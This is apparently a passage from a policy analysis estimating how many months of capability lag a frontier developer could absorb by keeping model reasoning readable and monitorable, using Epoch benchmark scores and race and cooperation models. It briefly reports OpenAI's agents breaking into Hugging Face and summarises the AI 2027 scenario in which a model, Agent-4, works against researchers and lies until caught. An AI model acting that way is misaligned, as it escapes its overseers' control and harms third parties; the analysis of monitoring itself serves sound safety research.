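Almost every measure discussed so far would have required some company to accept a weaker or more expensive model. People often reject such measures, arguing that a company that adopted them could not compete, but they rarely estimate how large a disadvantage a company could accept and still compete. A rough estimate is possible because researchers track how fast the best models improve and how far behind the others are.

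### From points to months

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. If keeping a model's reasoning readable lowered its score, the delay would be:

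months lost = points lost ÷ 14 × 12

A method that cost 5 points would therefore cost about 4.3 months.

The 5-point figure is invented to illustrate scale. Nobody has measured, in ECI points, how much capability a frontier model loses by being kept readable. Even the best-documented loss, a slight drop in coding performance from DeepSeek's language reward, comes from a small model and can't be converted into an ECI score.

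### How far apart the developers are

Epoch AI's scores up to mid-August 2026 allow a comparison of each developer's best model with the leader's.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
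| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

If Anthropic had given up 5 points, Fable 5 would have scored about the same as Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The same loss would have moved Google from fourth place to last.

These gaps change quickly. By late October Google had come within 3 points of the lead, or 2.6 months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its Gemini 4 Argon at 166, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra level at 169. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported. That put Anthropic 5 points ahead, but only briefly. By the end of the month GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are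 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Small differences in score mean little. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, far wider than Anthropic's August lead over OpenAI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, another Epoch analysis, gives Astra 166 instead of 169. A drop of a point or two from making a model legible would be lost in this uncertainty, though customers might still notice it in the work they care about. Lee's scores by field put Astra first in mathematics, with 170, but behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167.

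Converting points to months adds more uncertainty because companies release models in steps, a problem scaling01 discusses in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Gemini 3.7 Flash, released on 13 August, scored between OpenAI's earlier record holders from February and March. Google is 6.2 months behind counting from the February model, or 5.3 months counting from the March model. The table's method gives 4.6 months. scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines, which also gives about 6.2 months here.

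A closed developer also has to stay ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download. From January to late May 2026, the best of these trailed by an average of 8 points. At 14 points of progress a year, that gap is almost seven months, but Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months, counting an open model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer clearly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't release all of their best models. Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

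If Anthropic or OpenAI had been set back 4.3 months, it would therefore have lost its place at the very top but usually stayed slightly ahead of the best free alternative.

### Costs that grow each year

The size of a loss matters less than whether it grows. Suppose one company loses 5 points once and then improves as fast as everyone else, so it stays 5 points behind. Two others lose nothing at first but improve by only 12 or 7 points a year instead of 14, so they fall another 2 or 7 points behind each year.

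| | Behind after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 5 points once | 5 points (4.3 months) | 5 points (4.3 months) | 5 points (4.3 months) |
| Improves by 12 points a year | 2 points (1.7 months) | 4 points (3.4 months) | 6 points (5.1 months) |
| Improves by 7 points a year | 7 points (6 months) | 14 points (12 months) | 21 points (18 months) |

The company in the bottom row is plausible. Training with OpenAI's prover-verifier game added only about half as much accuracy as ordinary training would have. A company that lost half of its progress in every generation would soon be irrelevant at the frontier, no matter how readable its models were.

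Before reasoning models appeared, the highest score in Epoch AI's data rose by only 6 points a year. By the end of February 2025, the trend for reasoning models was about 8 points above the trend for other models, and the gap was widening by 8 points a year. A developer that had refused to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason would probably have fallen steadily behind. This is the strongest numerical evidence against the hopes that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had for language agents in 2023.

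Extra computing is a different kind of cost. A company pays it every time it trains or runs a model, but if it stays at the same percentage, the company doesn't fall further behind each year. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a developer's training budget grows at the same rate, the delay is:

months lost = 12 × log(computing needed ÷ computing rivals need) ÷ log(2.5)

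| Training computing needed for the same model | Months lost |
|---|---|
| 7% more | 0.9 |
| 22% more | 2.6 |
| 3 times as much | 14 |
| 10 times as much | 30 |

The top two rows show the range that the *SMELT* comparison implies for a developer that refuses to loop its layers. A co-author of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy study guessed that coordination would fail at three times, and the median guess about latent reasoning by the time of AGI was ten times. A company that gives up only looping falls less than three months behind. If the guess about AGI is right, avoiding latent reasoning would eventually put a developer two and a half years behind, which is more than any gap between today's leading developers.

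The computing needed to run a model matters most to customers who don't need the best one. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. For those tasks, a developer might lose fewer sales by giving up a few points of capability than by charging 40% more for longer reasoning. Fortune's coverage of Astra (2026) also reported that many businesses were complaining about the price of the most advanced models.

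Still, each new generation of models saves a lot of time. OpenAI found that Astra did simulated computer tasks better than GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with Sol's 75. The mutual-information reward lengthened reasoning by up to 44%. If it made the whole task 44% longer, Astra would take about 58 minutes and still be faster than Sol. But customers would compare Astra with rivals' current models, and a rival that matched it without the extra reasoning would finish in 40 minutes.

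A one-off loss can also grow if companies use their models to build the next ones. Pachocki expects AI systems to increasingly drive their own development. A company with weaker research agents would then improve more slowly, and a 5-point gap might grow to 6 or 7 points the next year. The calculation of 4.3 months holds only if the gap doesn't grow in this way.

### When a developer cuts safety

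Whether a company accepts such a loss depends on what it expects its rivals to do. In *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Otherwise, a team values its own victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

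When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader chooses:

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the second team accepts losing, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To win, it would have to reduce its own safety to just under 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so it would gain nothing. If the leader had chosen 0.8, the second team would have overtaken it, because it could have won with a safety level of almost 0.5, which is more than the 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 it would get by losing.

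A leader can therefore give up more than its lead for safety if its rivals wouldn't much mind losing to it. But when two teams are level, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in October, the formula gives zero safety if there is any enmity between them. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that additional teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, better information about everyone's abilities can increase it too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety it must cut to win. Public rankings such as Epoch AI's could have this effect. Reports on monitorability are less likely to, since they mainly show how careful a rival has been.

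Real companies face less pressure than the teams in the model, where only the winner gets anything for its own work. Google was months behind for most of 2026 and still sold its AI models. The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield considered a more ordinary market in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition can lead companies to invest too little in safety even when all of them would be better off investing more. Some invented profits for one company show how this works:

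| | Rival stays readable | Rival becomes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays readable | 8 | 4 |
| Company becomes opaque | 10 | 6 |

Becoming opaque earns the company 2 more whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both become opaque and earn 6 each, although they could have earned 8 each if both had stayed readable.

Askell and her co-authors identified five things that make cooperation more likely. The first is more trust between companies, for instance because an outside evaluator checks their designs. The second is a larger benefit to both companies when both cooperate (the 8). The third is a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone (the 4), as when a government buys only readable models. The fourth is a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival (the 10), as would happen if a court held missing reasoning against the company that exploited its rival.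 The fifth is a worse outcome for everyone when nobody cooperates (the 6), for example because accidents turn customers against AI. None of these requires companies to care more about safety than they do now.

### Whether readable reasoning pays for itself

Suppose readable reasoning also saves a company 3 by reducing wasted training, failed products and accidents. The top row of the table becomes 11 and 7. Staying readable is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so no pledge or law would be needed.

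There is good evidence that readable reasoning has some commercial value. It helped OpenAI find hacks that would have wasted training. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI and get harder to interpret as models improve. Reading the reasoning lets researchers see how a model arrives at its behaviour as well as what it does. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users mainly to protect it from pressure during training, and only second to stop rivals from copying it.

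Customer trust is a weaker incentive because most users of a frontier model never see its full reasoning. They benefit indirectly when the developer reads it and prevents a failure.

Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, made a stronger claim after Astra's release. Carroll expects monitorability and control to become a major bottleneck for responsible AI development quite soon, because the same small amount of misalignment becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. A simple formula makes the argument clearer:

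expected harm = rate of misbehaviour × harm per case × share of cases the monitor misses

If a new model misbehaves as often as the old one but can do twice as much harm each time, the monitor has to miss half as many cases to keep the expected harm the same. A company that can't improve its monitor would have to delay releasing the model, and a less capable model with readable reasoning might then reach customers first.

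Carroll's word "responsible" matters because a company that ignores the risk has no bottleneck until its models fail in ways that customers notice. Much of the harm may fall on others, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a company's own savings will usually be smaller than the benefit to society. Any monitor that works would bring the same savings, so a company that learned to read its models' internal states well enough would have less reason to pay for readable text.

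### What companies did when they had to choose

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of safety testing. It could easily wait that long without falling behind its competitors. In Epoch AI's data, no model scored higher than GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus, almost a year after GPT-4's release.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight models in years, to run more safety tests. Sam Altman pointed out that a company can't take back weights once they are public. OpenAI released the models less than a month later. The delay put little at risk, since the larger model scored 140.7 on the ECI and GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after it, scored 150. Both delays show that a company will wait for safety reasons when it has little to lose, but neither concerned readable reasoning.

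Astra was a direct test of Carroll's claim, and OpenAI went ahead with it despite the drop in monitorability. On Lee's figures, Astra put OpenAI 2 points ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Without it, OpenAI's best model would have been GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 points, or 1.7 months, behind. By that measure, waiting doesn't look ruinous. But the index doesn't measure the sales and attention a launch brings, and Anthropic caught up with Astra within about seven weeks.

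So in September 2026, the loss of monitorability was not yet enough to stop a release. But a list of public models is inconclusive evidence, because it leaves out any model that a company built and then withheld. Carroll was also predicting what would happen soon, and each further loss of monitorability makes the prediction more plausible.

In an essay from the same week, Pachocki argues that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. But he also explains that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

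### A return to readable reasoning in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, a leading company adopts latent reasoning and later gives it up.

The company, OpenBrain, switches to "neuralese" in March 2027 because it makes models far more capable. By autumn its researchers suspect that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. An employee leaks the evidence, and the government joins OpenBrain's leaders on an oversight committee. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, which forces the copies to communicate in English. Investigators then catch the model lying and shut it down.

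OpenBrain goes back to its older training methods and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English and depends on what it writes. Safer-1 is less capable than Agent-4 and has much the same bad aims, but researchers can now see them. They use what they learn to train better-aligned successors, which eventually overtake Agent-4.

To keep OpenBrain ahead in the meantime, the president uses emergency powers to close rival American projects and transfer most of their computing to it. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%, a 2.5-fold increase equal to about a year of growth at the industry's recent rate. That is several times the increase needed to make up for not looping, but it would not make up for the tenfold disadvantage that some safety researchers expected from giving up latent reasoning altogether.

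The ending depends on several political conditions:

- Someone finds convincing evidence of misalignment in time, and the public hears about it.
- The government has real authority over the leading company and is willing to slow it down during a race with China.
- One American company is clearly ahead, so the president knows which project to keep.
- The president is willing to close the others and can do so legally.
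- China doesn't catch up during the retraining, and later accepts an agreement that both countries can verify.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not present this ending as a recommendation, and they considered its technical assumptions optimistic.

In the real market of late 2026, unlike in the story, no American company is clearly ahead, so closing all but one project would mean choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI when their best models are about equally capable. Both companies and their closest rivals are subject to American law, which could require them all to accept the same loss. American companies also have more time than in the story. They lead China by an average of seven months, while the story's Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. A one-off loss of 5 points, or 4.3 months, would fit within that average lead, though not within the smallest lead of four months. If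 readable reasoning instead halved American progress to 7 points a year while China continued at 14, the average lead would be gone in about 14 months.
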